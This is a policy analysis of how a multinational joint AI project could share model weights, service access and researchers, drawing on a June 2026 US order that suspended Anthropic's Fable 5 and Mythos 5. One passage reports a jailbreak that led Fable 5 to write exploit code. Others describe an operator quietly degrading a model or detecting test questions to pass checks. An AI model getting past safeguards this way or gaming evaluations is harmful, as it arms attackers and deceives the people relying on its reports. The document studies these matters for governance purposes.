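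Splitting the model's layers among nine founders so that any six hold all of them is far weaker than splitting a key, though it formally meets Forethought's six-of-nine rule without needing one. Five pieces of a six-of-nine key reveal nothing about the key, whereas five founders would hold 125 of the 126 layers, almost the entire model. Researchers have removed single layers from large models and usually found that the rest still worked fairly well, so five founders might be able to use the model without a sixth.

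### The security cost of more sites

Every site that can read the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of a theft over five years is then about 5% with one site and 36% with nine. If each of the nine sites instead held only one piece of a key that takes six pieces to use, a thief would have to rob six sites, and the chance would fall to around one in a million.

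That last figure applies only while the model stays locked. If all nine countries also run the model, each has readable weights, and the risk returns to 36%. In practice, the sites' risks would also be linked, because sites tend to use the same software and one flaw could expose them all.

A leak from one partner's poorly secured contractor can expose every partner's secrets. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He copied centrifuge designs, including German ones, and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

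Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a security standard meant to resist an operation by 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep each set of systems that can read the weights inside one building, ban direct network links between those buildings, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit of 125 kilobytes per second as an example, at which copying out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. Such a limit could stop a hacker, but a host state could remove it or take the drives out of the building.

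These rules conflict with most ways of sharing the model. At 125 kilobytes per second, a model with its layers split between two countries could generate fewer than four tokens a second across all its users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites might become infeasible. They suggest one speculative alternative, in which couriers carry updates between sites on drives once a day. They are still looking for evidence that long-distance links can be made safe enough.

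The members would have to decide whether they fear outsiders or the host more. Keeping the weights at a single, highly secure site gives outsiders the fewest ways in, but the host then holds all of them. Two or three training sites in different countries seem a reasonable compromise, since they prevent one host from stopping the project and add far less security risk than nine sites would. Forethought lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of involving more countries.

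The members' own security agencies would probably have to help protect the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without government help. In a joint project, though, the government giving that help might also be the most able to take the weights. Agencies from at least two members would need to inspect each site, so that they could watch each other.

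### Custody during training and afterwards

A finished model is an unchanging file that the project can encrypt and lock away. During training, however, the weights change at every step, and the chips need to read them constantly. Engineers also save copies regularly to restart from after a failure, and the project must guard each copy.

If a host took the copy of the weights at its DiLoCo site four months into a six-month run, it would have a model with two-thirds of its training done, and could finish training it if it had enough chips.

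Layer splitting would prevent this. It suits training better than conversation because the sites can work on many batches of text at once and delays matter less. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 2.6 million tokens a second in training. If two countries had each held half the layers, they would have had to exchange about 0.7 terabits per second in each direction, which would fit on a 1-terabit link. The Pluralis-8B run split its model in a similar way, though that model was about fifty times smaller.

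Confidential computing is less advanced for training than for inference. Gekker and colleagues say that most current work deals with inference, even though training also exposes unfinished models and valuable data. Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown from confidential computing depends partly on how much time processors spend exchanging encrypted data, and training usually involves a lot of this exchange.

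*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that would automatically encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model on approved machines, but could not use it elsewhere until an international body, or several parties acting together, released the key. The project's founders could be those parties, but they would need chips with this feature before the training run began.

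After training, the members could agree to erase every copy of the weights except the encrypted one. Inspectors can watch a host wipe its drives, but they cannot prove that the host has no other copy. The founders would therefore need to set up the split key and any protected hardware before training starts. Otherwise, the host would have months to make a copy before the model was finished.

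## Who controls access to the running model

A member without a usable copy of the weights has to send its questions to whoever runs the model, so it depends on that operator and on any government that can give the operator orders. In June 2026 the US gave such an order under its export controls, apparently the first aimed at particular AI models, and customers around the world lost access to two models within hours.

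### From a question to an answer

Suppose an engineer at a German ministry asks the project's model to check some software for security flaws. The request goes through six stages, and the operator can interfere at each one:

1. The ministry's computer sends the question with a digital key that identifies its account. If the operator rejects the key, everyone using that account loses access.
2. The operator's system checks how much the account has already used, and can cap the volume.
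3. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests, screens the question. It can block the question or send it to a different model.
4. The question waits for a free processor. The operator decides who goes first.
5. The model works out an answer, following standing instructions that the engineer can't see. The operator can cut the time it spends reasoning, or load a cheaper version.
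6. The operator checks the answer and stores it in a log with the question.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses several of these powers openly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to its Fable 5 model, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In the first week of July, it also let most subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

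An operator can reserve capabilities for favoured users without training a second model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while approved organisations get Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and can find and exploit software flaws. A joint project could likewise give some members a less restricted version than others.

The logs create the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which is a sensible precaution. But anyone who read a log of the German ministry's questions would also learn which software the ministry uses and where it might be vulnerable.

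### How members could detect a weaker model

A member that is refused access gets an error message it can show to its partners, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like any other bad answer. Models respond differently each time, operators change their software often, and an operator can always blame a poor result on heavy demand or an oversensitive classifier. In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic took weeks to resolve them, even though it had full access to its own systems and wanted to fix the problem.

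Members can detect delays by timing responses. To check quality, Germany and another member could send the same test questions through their own accounts and compare scores. Suppose the full model gets 80% right. The table shows how many questions each country would need for an 80% chance of detecting a weaker model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Weaker model's score | Questions per country |
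|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |

Members could therefore spot a large downgrade in an afternoon, but a small one would take persistence.

The operator could cheat by recognising the test questions and using the full model only for those. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests. Members should take their questions from real work, change them often and send them through ordinary accounts. They should also test each sensitive subject separately, since an operator might weaken the model only on chip design, for example.

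Members could check the running model more reliably if they had a trusted copy to compare it with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's open models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. The test cannot show whether a service changed the model by mistake or on purpose, for example to save money. Confidential computing could directly identify the version being run, as long as members trusted the hardware.

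### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, according to The Edge Singapore. This included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

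Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. More broadly, the government feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

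Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government recalled models across the industry for such findings. The company accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

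Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. The company had a commercial interest in this result, but the letter contained no technical argument to compare it with.

Access returned in stages, starting with US organizations. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) says the release covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

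In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future ones and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter". The department could require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

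### What allies lost and how they responded

Key judged the disruption small because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The order had a greater effect on cyber defence. It stopped Australian security agencies from working with Mythos, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Some organisations may also have depended on the models without knowing it. National Law Review warned companies that the restrictions could cover software that passed questions to either model in the background.

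Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had made such a request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, which cites Politico.

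In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had become a critical weakness. The minister replied that Britain wanted to develop "technologies that no one else can do without", as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports. Such technologies would give Britain a chokepoint of its own.

The European Commission warned that security measures should not discriminate against partners. By 1 July it had access to a cyber model from OpenAI, another American company, and was seeking access to Mythos, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Having a second American supplier gave the Commission limited protection, because OpenAI had just delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. An Emirati minister told Axios that trusted partners should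 help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The uncertainty continued after the US lifted the order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

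Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to exclude them, but nobody confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which cites a Financial Times report. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

Later in September, reports suggested that both companies would withhold new models from the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British testing, according to reporting from The Telegraph (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

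### The rules that followed

Most of the arrangements made since June are voluntary. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Six companies signed a White House accord in September. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

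The November 2026 rule on chips is binding. It lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule resembles the June letter but applies to hardware. A supplier also needs a licence if remote access to its chips will be used to train or supply models for Chinese and other restricted organisations, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

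WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorizes the whole rule, because BIS had previously advised that computing services fell outside export controls, so a court might narrow the rule. None of these arrangements promises allied governments notice before a cut-off, a way to appeal, or continued service.

### How far the case applies to a joint project

The June order took effect in an evening, while withholding chips may take years to have its full effect. But the order also hurt the US, because American customers lost the models too. In a joint project, each member's ministries would probably sign in through government accounts. The operator could then cut off one member and keep serving the rest, so the host would lose less than the US did in June.

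Members might also have fewer alternatives than Anthropic's customers, who could switch to Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model the same day. Under Forethought's plan, members would need approval to train their own powerful models, and MAGIC would ban advanced development outside the project.

The case is much weaker evidence of how a host would treat its partners. The US gave an order to a private company, and no foreign government had a vote in that company or a treaty guaranteeing access. The order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse, and the published accounts describe no demands on allied governments. A host might be more reluctant to break a treaty with countries that had paid for the model.

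NATO is a closer comparison, since it is a group of governments that relies partly on one American operator. Its communications agency uses OpenAI's cyber defence models and has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. The US has not cut off the service, so nobody knows how NATO would cope without it.

### The prosecutor's email

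The International Criminal Court in The Hague also belongs to many governments. In February 2025 the US imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but did not make clear who had switched off his account. If Microsoft did, an operator cut off an international official because of its home government's sanctions. If the court did it to protect the rest of its service, the sanctions had much the same effect without the operator refusing service.

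Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. This promise may help in a long dispute, but a company with 90 minutes to respond can hardly get a court ruling in time. The International Criminal Court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

### Guaranteed quotas

A treaty could guarantee each member a minimum number of tokens a day. It would also have to specify the model version and a maximum waiting time, or the operator could meet the quota with an outdated model or slow responses.

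Quotas would make the project only slightly less safe. One operator would still run the model, so it could withdraw a faulty version everywhere and ban people who misused it. To allow this, a quota would need an exception for emergencies, which a government could abuse. The US, for example, could have justified the June order as an emergency measure.

The members could require any suspension to apply to all of them equally and to expire after 14 days unless two-thirds of the founders renewed it. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the US lifted it. However, a host willing to break the treaty could also ignore the time limit.

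### Several operators

Having several sellers did not protect Anthropic's customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, but access through all three stopped. All three companies are American and were selling a model that Anthropic had to withdraw.

Extra operators would help if they were under different governments and each had a working copy of the model and spare capacity. With three equal operators, each would have to leave a third of its machines free so that any two could carry the full load if one stopped.

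The project would lose some control over misuse. A user banned by one operator could go to another, and an attacker could divide a suspicious job among all three so that none saw the whole pattern. The operators could prevent this by sharing their logs, but more governments might then be able to read every member's questions. Recalling the model would work only if all three operators carried it out.

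### A local copy for each member

A member that ran its own copy could keep working whatever the host did, provided it had enough processors. NATO's peak of 300 billion tokens a month averages about 116,000 a second. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B (1,000 tokens a second on 16 processors), handling that load would take roughly 1,850 processors.

This is a rough estimate. NATO's total includes the text it sends to the model, which processors handle faster than the text they generate, but a real service would need extra machines for busy periods. Even so, 1,850 processors is about a sixth of what the seven EFAI governments are considering contributing to their laboratory. Many members could afford to run a finished model even if they could never train one.

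Local copies would severely weaken the project's control over the model. In June Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to all its users. With local copies, each member would decide whether to install such an update, and nobody could force a member to withdraw a dangerous model. A member could also remove the classifiers, since they are separate from the model. Nine local copies of Fable 5 would therefore let nine governments run something close to Mythos 5, and a thief who stole any one copy could do the same.

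### Escrowed copies

Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. The supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A joint project could store an encrypted copy of its model in every member state and release the key if the operator stopped serving a member.

Until the key was released, the operator could still recall the model, screen requests and investigate misuse. After that, it would permanently lose those powers over the released copies, so the condition for releasing the key matters a great deal. For example, the key could be released if a member received less than half its quota for a set number of days and two-thirds of the founders had not approved a suspension.

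If the limit had been 14 days in June, the escrow would have released the models permanently over a dispute that ended four days later. A 30-day limit would have avoided this, but it would make a member facing a genuine cut-off wait a month. Members could use an older model in the meantime, so the longer limit seems better.

Quiet degradation might never set off the trigger, because the member would still receive its full number of tokens. The treaty would have to accept results from agreed quality tests as evidence. It would also have to specify who releases the key. If six of the nine founders had to agree, the US and three allies could block the release.

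The operator could also undermine the escrow by depositing an old model or a corrupted file. To prevent this, the founders could approve a new version for service only after decrypting the deposited copy on protected hardware and checking its answers. Each member would also need machines ready to run the model, since a key alone would not restore service.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A member without a local or escrowed copy could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and a year earlier it had estimated about a year. Both figures are old and rely mainly on benchmark scores, which may miss weaknesses in real work, so six months is a reasonable working assumption for the lag.

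A member cut off in December 2026 would then fall back to roughly the frontier of June 2026, when Fable 5 came out. As long as developers kept publishing new weights, the member would stay about six months behind.

The fallback also reduces the host's leverage. Suppose a member would lose €20 million a month without the project's model and would need 12 months to arrange full replacement access, for a total loss of €240 million. An open-weight model that could do 70% of the work, measured by value, would reduce the loss to €72 million. These numbers are invented, and the percentage would vary greatly between uses. A six-month lag might hardly matter for translating documents but could be dangerous in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model might find flaws that the defender's model missed.

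Anthropic's tests in June are mildly encouraging on this point. One of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights. But the tests covered a handful of simple flaws, so they give little idea of how Kimi would compare with Mythos 5 on hard ones.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model or monitor everyone who uses it, whether or not a joint project relies on one as a backup. The bigger risk for the project is that developers stop releasing them. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, and they or their government could decide to keep the next ones private. Members could keep using the copies they had downloaded, but those would fall further behind the frontier by about a month every month.

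## Researchers' visas, clearances and nationality

A member that wants to build the next model without its partners needs researchers who worked on the last one. In a joint project, many of these researchers would live in another member's country, on its visas and under its secrecy laws. That country could send them home or keep them away from the important work, without restricting access to chips or model weights.

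### Four gates

A foreign researcher has to meet four requirements before she can handle the project's most sensitive systems. This table covers the US, which would host half the compute under Forethought's plan.

| Gate | Who decides | Typical time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | State Department consulates, then border officers | Weeks, or months if officials order extra security checks | Almost none; courts rarely review a consulate's refusal |
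| Work | US Citizenship and Immigration Services | About 15 working days with a fast-track fee, often months without | To an internal office, then to a federal court |
| Security clearance | Her own government vets her; the host agency decides whether to accept the result | Several months to more than a year | Internal only; courts won't rule on whether someone deserves a clearance |
| Controlled technology | BIS, the export-control office, often after consulting other departments | 62 days on average in 2025 | To a senior Commerce Department official; courts have little power to intervene |

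The 62 days is the average that BIS gives for all its export licences, not only those for people.

A US president can bar whole groups of foreigners from entering the country by proclamation, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. Work visas can also become much more expensive with little warning. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, with less than two days' notice.

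Immigration enforcement can also disrupt the work of engineers from allied countries. In September 2025, immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia and detained more than 300 South Koreans. Many were installing equipment on short-term visas or visa waivers. They flew home a week later, and Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two to three months. The plant lost these specialists even though there is no sign that Washington meant to put pressure on Seoul.

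The US normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A German researcher would instead use her German clearance, which the US accepts under an agreement between the two governments. The agency in charge of the site would still decide whether she needed to know a particular secret.

### A German researcher and the deemed export rule

The fourth gate is the least familiar. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to her country, known as a deemed export. Suppose the German researcher has a work visa and a job at the project's site in Virginia, where she will work directly on the model weights. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) set out most of what happens next:

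1. The employer checks her status. She is a foreign person because she has a visa. The rule would not apply to a German colleague with a green card, or to a refugee.
2. It checks whether the US controls the weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created a control for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. The November 2026 chip rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. She therefore probably needs no licence today. But the US could bring the control back, so the remaining steps assume that it has.
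3. It asks whether she will receive technology or source code. Working on the weights probably counts, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, while sending questions to the model may not, because a user never sees the weights or the code.
4. It identifies the country. BIS looks at her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, which is German. If she had grown up in Iran and become German later, she would still count as German. US arms-export rules look at every citizenship a person has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, so moving the weights onto the arms list could shut her out.
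5. It checks whether an export to Germany needs a licence. The 2025 rule required one for every country but presumed approval for close allies. It also exempted "permanent regular employees" of certain companies, according to National Law Review. A researcher on loan from a German university might not have qualified.
6. If she needs a licence, the employer applies for her alone, since BIS returns applications that name more than one person. It sends her passport, visa, work permit and CV, and explains any gaps in her career. It also describes her exact duties and how it will stop unauthorised foreigners from seeing the same technology.
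7. BIS approves the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The licence lasts only while her visa and work permit are valid.

Under the last condition, if immigration officials cancel the researcher's visa, she also loses her export licence, even if BIS has no objection to her.

The applications would give the US detailed information about the project's staff, a panopticon effect. A project with 300 foreign researchers would have to file 300 applications, which together would show what each researcher worked on, what they had published and whether they had served in an army.

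Three hundred applications would add only about 1% to the roughly 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025, so it could approve them quickly if Washington wanted it to. The other members would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Other departments have 30 days to comment on an application, and disputes go up through two committees, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The clock stops while an applicant answers a question, so officials can gain time by asking one. In CSIS's 2026 survey, 58% of respondents reported average waits of over 180 days, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The sample leaned towards chip-related exports, so a researcher might wait less.

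The US can impose a restriction much faster than it grants a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), the US government issued the June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, without a review by other departments, and the head of BIS said the order didn't need one.

The project's legal form also matters. US rules treat an international organisation as a foreign person, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop the model. If the US put export controls on the weights, that company might need a licence to give them to the project, even if they never left the building.

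### Recall by the home state

A researcher's own government can also ban her from working on the project. Forethought proposes such a ban as one of the threats that could be made against the US. It also suggests that foreign researchers may grow reluctant to help build AGI if they expect the US to dominate the result, so some might leave without being ordered to.

In October 2022 the US began requiring "US persons", meaning citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. American engineers at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. China has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the US, and the AI company DeepSeek has reportedly held some employees' passports.

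Germany would find it harder to call its researchers home, because its constitution and European law protect people's freedom to leave the country and choose their work. It could easily recall civil servants on loan to the project, but an engineer with an American employer could ignore the request. Germany has more leverage through her security clearance. If the US relies on German vetting, Germany can withdraw the clearance and block her from work that requires it. She could escape that leverage by settling permanently in the US, which would leave Germany worse off.

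### Atomic cooperation from 1943 to 1958

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the US in planning an atomic bomb, and it responded coolly when Roosevelt suggested working together. By the end of 1942 the American programme had overtaken the British one, and in January 1943 the US sharply reduced the information it shared. Churchill spent months trying to reverse this.

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else, or pass information to anyone else, without the other's consent. They would share research fully among people working on the same problems, but exchange information about large plants only where it would help to finish the bomb sooner. The American president would decide what commercial use Britain could make of the work after the war. A committee of three Americans, two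 Britons and one Canadian oversaw the arrangement.

About two dozen scientists from Britain went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others worked elsewhere in the US. The Americans let them into most of Los Alamos but kept them out of Hanford, where reactors produced the plutonium.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. After Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Congress did not know about it when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act banned most exchanges of atomic information with other countries and made no exception for Britain or Canada. Earlier that year, Congress had become less willing to trust its partners after news broke that a British physicist working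 in Canada had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

The British scientists had worked on so many parts of the Nagasaki bomb that between them they could largely reconstruct its design from memory after returning home. But they could no longer consult American files, and some still in the US reportedly lost access to papers they had written themselves. They knew much less about producing plutonium, though Britain gained some experience with reactors through its joint work in Canada.

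Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months later. The US had taken about three years from the summer of 1942, with far more money. Britain spent much of that time building reactors and a plutonium plant at Windscale, where the first reactor started in October 1950. The scientists' memories probably saved years of design work but did little to speed up construction.

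An agreement between partners about who may share information does not prevent spying. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, had also been giving the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain.

Britain still had some leverage because it shared control of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave the US the Congo's output for two years and gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. In return it received information on a short list of subjects that did not include weapon design. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

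The Quebec Agreement was a secret deal between two leaders, so a joint AI project with a published, ratified treaty would have a firmer legal basis. But under American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty inside the US. Researchers sent home would be in much the same position as the British in 1947. They would know how to build the model, but would need data centres to do it.

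### Visas for the 2025 UN General Assembly

The UN's headquarters agreement with the US bars American authorities from obstructing travel to or from the headquarters by member states' representatives or other people the UN invites, whatever their governments' relations with Washington. If these people need visas, the US must issue them free of charge and as quickly as possible.

On 29 August 2025, less than a month before world leaders were due to speak at the UN General Assembly, the State Department announced that it was refusing and revoking visas for Palestinian officials. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others. The department accused the Palestinian leadership of breaking past commitments and of using international courts against Israel. It exempted the Palestinian mission in New York, citing the UN headquarters agreement. Abbas's office said the refusals breached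 that agreement, and several European governments asked the US to reconsider.

To justify refusing visas to UN delegates, the US cites a security reservation that Congress attached when it approved the country's headquarters agreement with the UN. The UN disputes that the reservation allows this. The agreement provides for arbitration, but no tribunal could have ruled in time for the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, to attend the General Assembly. On 19 September the Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let him speak by video, and he did so six days later. When the US refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

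Palestine is only an observer at the UN, and the US was in open political conflict with its leaders. A full member of a joint project would have a stronger claim to visas and probably a friendlier host, but its researchers would find it harder to work around a refusal. Under the draft security standard from Thiergart and colleagues, a researcher in Berlin could join meetings by video but couldn't work on the weights remotely, and the project couldn't temporarily move a data centre to another country.

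### Where the leading researchers come from

A host that excludes foreign researchers also loses their work. Abecassis and colleagues claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the US and China, and that the bridge powers could therefore "call home" many of these researchers. They took the 100 most-cited people listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025 and looked up their origins and employers in public biographies.

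The word "or" makes the figure very broad. It counts a French researcher who has spent 20 years in California and an American who works in London. It excludes only people who come from one of the two leading countries and also work in one of them.

The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker offers a comparison. It studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and estimated these shares for roughly the top 2%:

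| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of first degree | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| Country of work | 57% | 12% | 31% |

Between 46% and 77% of this group would pass the Blueprint's test. The upper figure assumes that everyone working elsewhere also studied in the US or China. The Blueprint's 87% is therefore probably too high for the people now doing the leading research, although the two samples differ. Total citations favour older researchers, and the Google Scholar list includes only people who chose that label. MacroPolo's data are four years old and use the first degree as a stand-in for nationality.

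For a new project, the 31% who already work elsewhere are the easiest to recruit. The rest would have to move, and researchers often stay where they are. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked in the US in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, despite worsening relations between the two countries.

The US would still take a risk by shutting out foreign researchers. In MacroPolo's wider group, the top 20% of authors, only 37% of those working in the US had earned their first degree there. Many of the others now have green cards or American citizenship, so the deemed export rule does not affect them, but they could leave if they thought the country was becoming hostile to them.

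### Clearances and immunities

Mutual recognition of clearances would save months of vetting. NATO members already rely on each other's vetting, and the US has security agreements with Japan and South Korea. But recognition doesn't help with visas or export licences. After the US, Britain and Australia announced their AUKUS defence pact in September 2021, the US needed an act of Congress and almost three years to let most military technology move between them without individual licences.

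Immunities and travel documents would help with the first two gates. UN officials travel on a UN laissez-passer, and France and Switzerland give CERN's staff special residence cards. Similar documents would have helped the Korean engineers in Georgia. Immunities and documents would not help with the fourth gate, because BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include even diplomats among the people covered by the deemed export rule.

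The project's treaty would therefore need to provide a standing export licence for everyone the members had vetted. A host could object to a named person, but would have to give the other members its reasons within, say, 14 days. If it missed the deadline, the researcher could start work, so the host could not keep someone out by leaving a form unanswered. Congress would have to write the arrangement into American law, and could later repeal it.

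The treaty should also say who can exclude a whole country's researchers. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. CERN's member states made that decision together and based it on employer rather than nationality, so a Russian at a German university could stay.

### Several campuses and rotation

A second research campus in another member state would give excluded researchers somewhere to work. It would need its own compute and a copy of the code. Each campus would also need a critical mass of talented people, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, so two or three look more realistic than nine.

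American export rules could still apply at a campus outside the United States. If a South Korean at a Dutch campus saw technology subject to US export controls, American law could treat this as a "deemed reexport" to South Korea and require a licence. A campus would be safer from US pressure if it developed its own methods and code outside American jurisdiction.

Rotation would send staff between campuses every year or two, so each member would have people with recent experience of the whole system. It would also mean more paperwork, since BIS warns that moving a researcher between countries may require further licences.

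Rotation has a less obvious effect on leverage. Suppose a site has 50 essential systems, 40% of its staff are foreign, and the host expels all of them. If the knowledge is spread among staff at random, the two sides would be left with these gaps:

| People who understand each system | Systems that nobody left at the site understands | Systems that none of the expelled staff understands |
|---|---|---|
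| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | about 3 | about 11 |

If staff rotate so that three people understand each system instead of one, expelled staff will have far fewer gaps in their knowledge when they rebuild the project elsewhere. But the host will also have fewer gaps, about three instead of 20, so expelling them harms it less. Rotation is therefore most useful to members that have compute at home. Members without compute would get back researchers who couldn't use what they had learned, and the host would depend less on those researchers.

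### What people can carry

Researchers remember which methods failed, how to mix training data and what to do when a long training run becomes unstable. They can use this knowledge quickly if they have computers. For example, three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in spring 2023 and released a strong small model that September. They were free to leave their jobs and could rent American chips, which members in a dispute with the US might not be able to do.

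When researchers leave, the weights, datasets, experiment logs and most of the code stay behind. What they remember also goes out of date. The British took home the 1945 bomb design but not the improvements the Americans made afterwards, and AI methods change much faster than bomb designs did.

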